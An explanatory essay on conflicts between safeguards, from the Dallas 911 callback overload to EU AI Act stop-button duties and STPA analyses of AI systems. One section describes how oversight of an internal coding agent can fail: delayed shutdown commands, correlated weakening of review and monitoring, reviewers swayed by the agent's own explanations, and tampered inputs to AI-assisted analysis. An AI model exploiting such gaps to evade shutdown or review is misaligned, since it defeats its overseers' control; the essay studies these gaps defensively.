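As a precaution, call-takers at Dallas's emergency call centre had to ring back anyone who hung up before being answered, to find out whether there was an emergency. According to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile 911 Disruptions in Dallas Offer Cautionary Tale* (2017), the centre received 5,352 calls between 3 and 11 p.m. on 11 March 2017, compared with about 2,800 in an average eight-hour period. A babysitter spent half an hour on hold after a six-month-old boy fell from a bed, and the boy later died.

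Calling back people who had hung up was a precaution, but it made the 911 queue longer. Urgent Communications' *Dallas to increase staffing at PSAP after 911-related deaths* explains that people who got tired of waiting hung up and dialled again. Call-takers then tried to ring back about the first call but couldn't get through, because the person was already on hold for the second.

A rough calculation shows that a small share of callers hanging up can start this. An average of 2,800 calls in eight hours is 350 an hour. Suppose the centre can handle 400, and each person who hangs up creates two extra tasks, a return call and a repeat call, that each take as long as an ordinary call. If a share *h* of callers hang up once, the load is 350 × (1 + 2*h*), which reaches 400 when *h* is one in 14. Above that share, the queue grows, so more people hang up and the load rises further.

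Besides the return calls, understaffing was a problem. The city first blamed abandoned calls, but later agreed to add 12 call-takers a day, an increase of about 25%. With more staff, fewer people would have hung up.

The return-call rule would have passed a test on a quiet day. In a useful test, all the safeguards are on, far more requests than usual come in, and some people give up and try again. For the chatbot, the company could simulate a crisis-line outage that sends it thousands of distressed users at once. It is best to run such a test on a copy of the system, because overloading the real one could hurt its users.

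Testing under heavy load may still miss a conflict if the test takes place in the wrong setting. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company whose anti-theft device disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device worked on land, but a ferry's movement set it off. The rental cars could not drive off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

### Legal duties on stop functions

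Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to disregard or override its output.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

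The Act doesn't define "safe state", so the provider has to work out what it means for each system. High-risk uses include sorting emergency calls and serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. Stopping a system that sorts emergency calls is safe only if people can take over immediately. If the provider installed a stop button without planning for this, the system might pass a lax inspection but would not halt in a safe state.

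California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down promptly and completely. It would also have required them to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it selected models by cost and size rather than by how people used them. Senate Bill 53, which California enacted a year later, has no such shutdown requirement.

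The vetoed clause addressed the conflict but did not resolve it. The words "take into account" leave unclear what a developer should do if a misbehaving model also helps to run a power grid. The decision would be much easier if the grid operator had a tested way to run the grid without the model, so a stronger rule could require such a fallback before anyone relies on a model for an essential service.

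### How well the methods work on AI systems

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an imagined AI company that uses a coding agent internally and already has monitoring, human review and restrictions on what the agent can do.

An STPA analysis found that the command to shut down an agent might come too late. The warning could sit in a queue, or the company's decision procedure could take too long. If that procedure exists to prevent mistaken shutdowns, its delay is a safeguard conflict.

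Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis is a method for finding gaps in a system's early plans. As the plans, the researchers used AI companies' published safety frameworks and other public documents. These named someone who could expand the use of a model but no counterpart who could restrict it. The companies may well have such a person without saying so publicly.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method is a way to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to a serious problem. Here, one set of company policies governed the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring, so pressure to work faster could weaken all the safeguards at once. Reviewers might also be less independent than they seem, because they read the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code.

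Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of these problems occur in practice. They also had no list of known conflicts to compare with their results, so they couldn't tell what the methods missed. Functional resonance analysis is also limited by its assumption that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls.

STPA can also be applied to the tools that perform it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) analysed AI-assisted safety tools and found hazards such as reports released with unresolved validation errors and tampered system descriptions that steer the analysis.

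Leveson and Thomas claim that, in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson invented the method, so they are not neutral. A controlled experiment published in 2016 supports the claim about finding scenarios better than the claim about cost. It compared STPA with fault trees and with failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component could fail. People using STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those using failure mode analysis and 21% higher than those using fault trees. But they took 28 minutes longer on average than the fault tree group, which was the fastest.

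The extra time may be worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. Google judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented the incidents. However, an important defect is easier to recognise after it has caused an incident.

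STPA can also miss hazards that are specific to machine learning. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes an extended version, DeepSTPA, which also covers the development process and the detailed functions of the learned components. In the paper's comparison, standard STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but it was simpler and quicker.

It is unclear how far analysts agree. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different people would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, but they did not test this. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) also left this test to future work. It found that fixed steps for drawing the control structure helped its own analysts organise their thinking, which may make results more consistent.

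A company could have two teams analyse the same chatbot separately, then use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many conflicts both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 conflicts and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, so that together they have found 25. The second team found half of the first team's conflicts. If the teams worked independently and all conflicts were equally easy to find, it would also have found about half of all the conflicts. The total would then be about 30, with about five still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious conflicts. Teams that use the same AI model to suggest scenarios would probably overlap even more, which would lower the estimate of undiscovered conflicts even if the teams had found no more of them.
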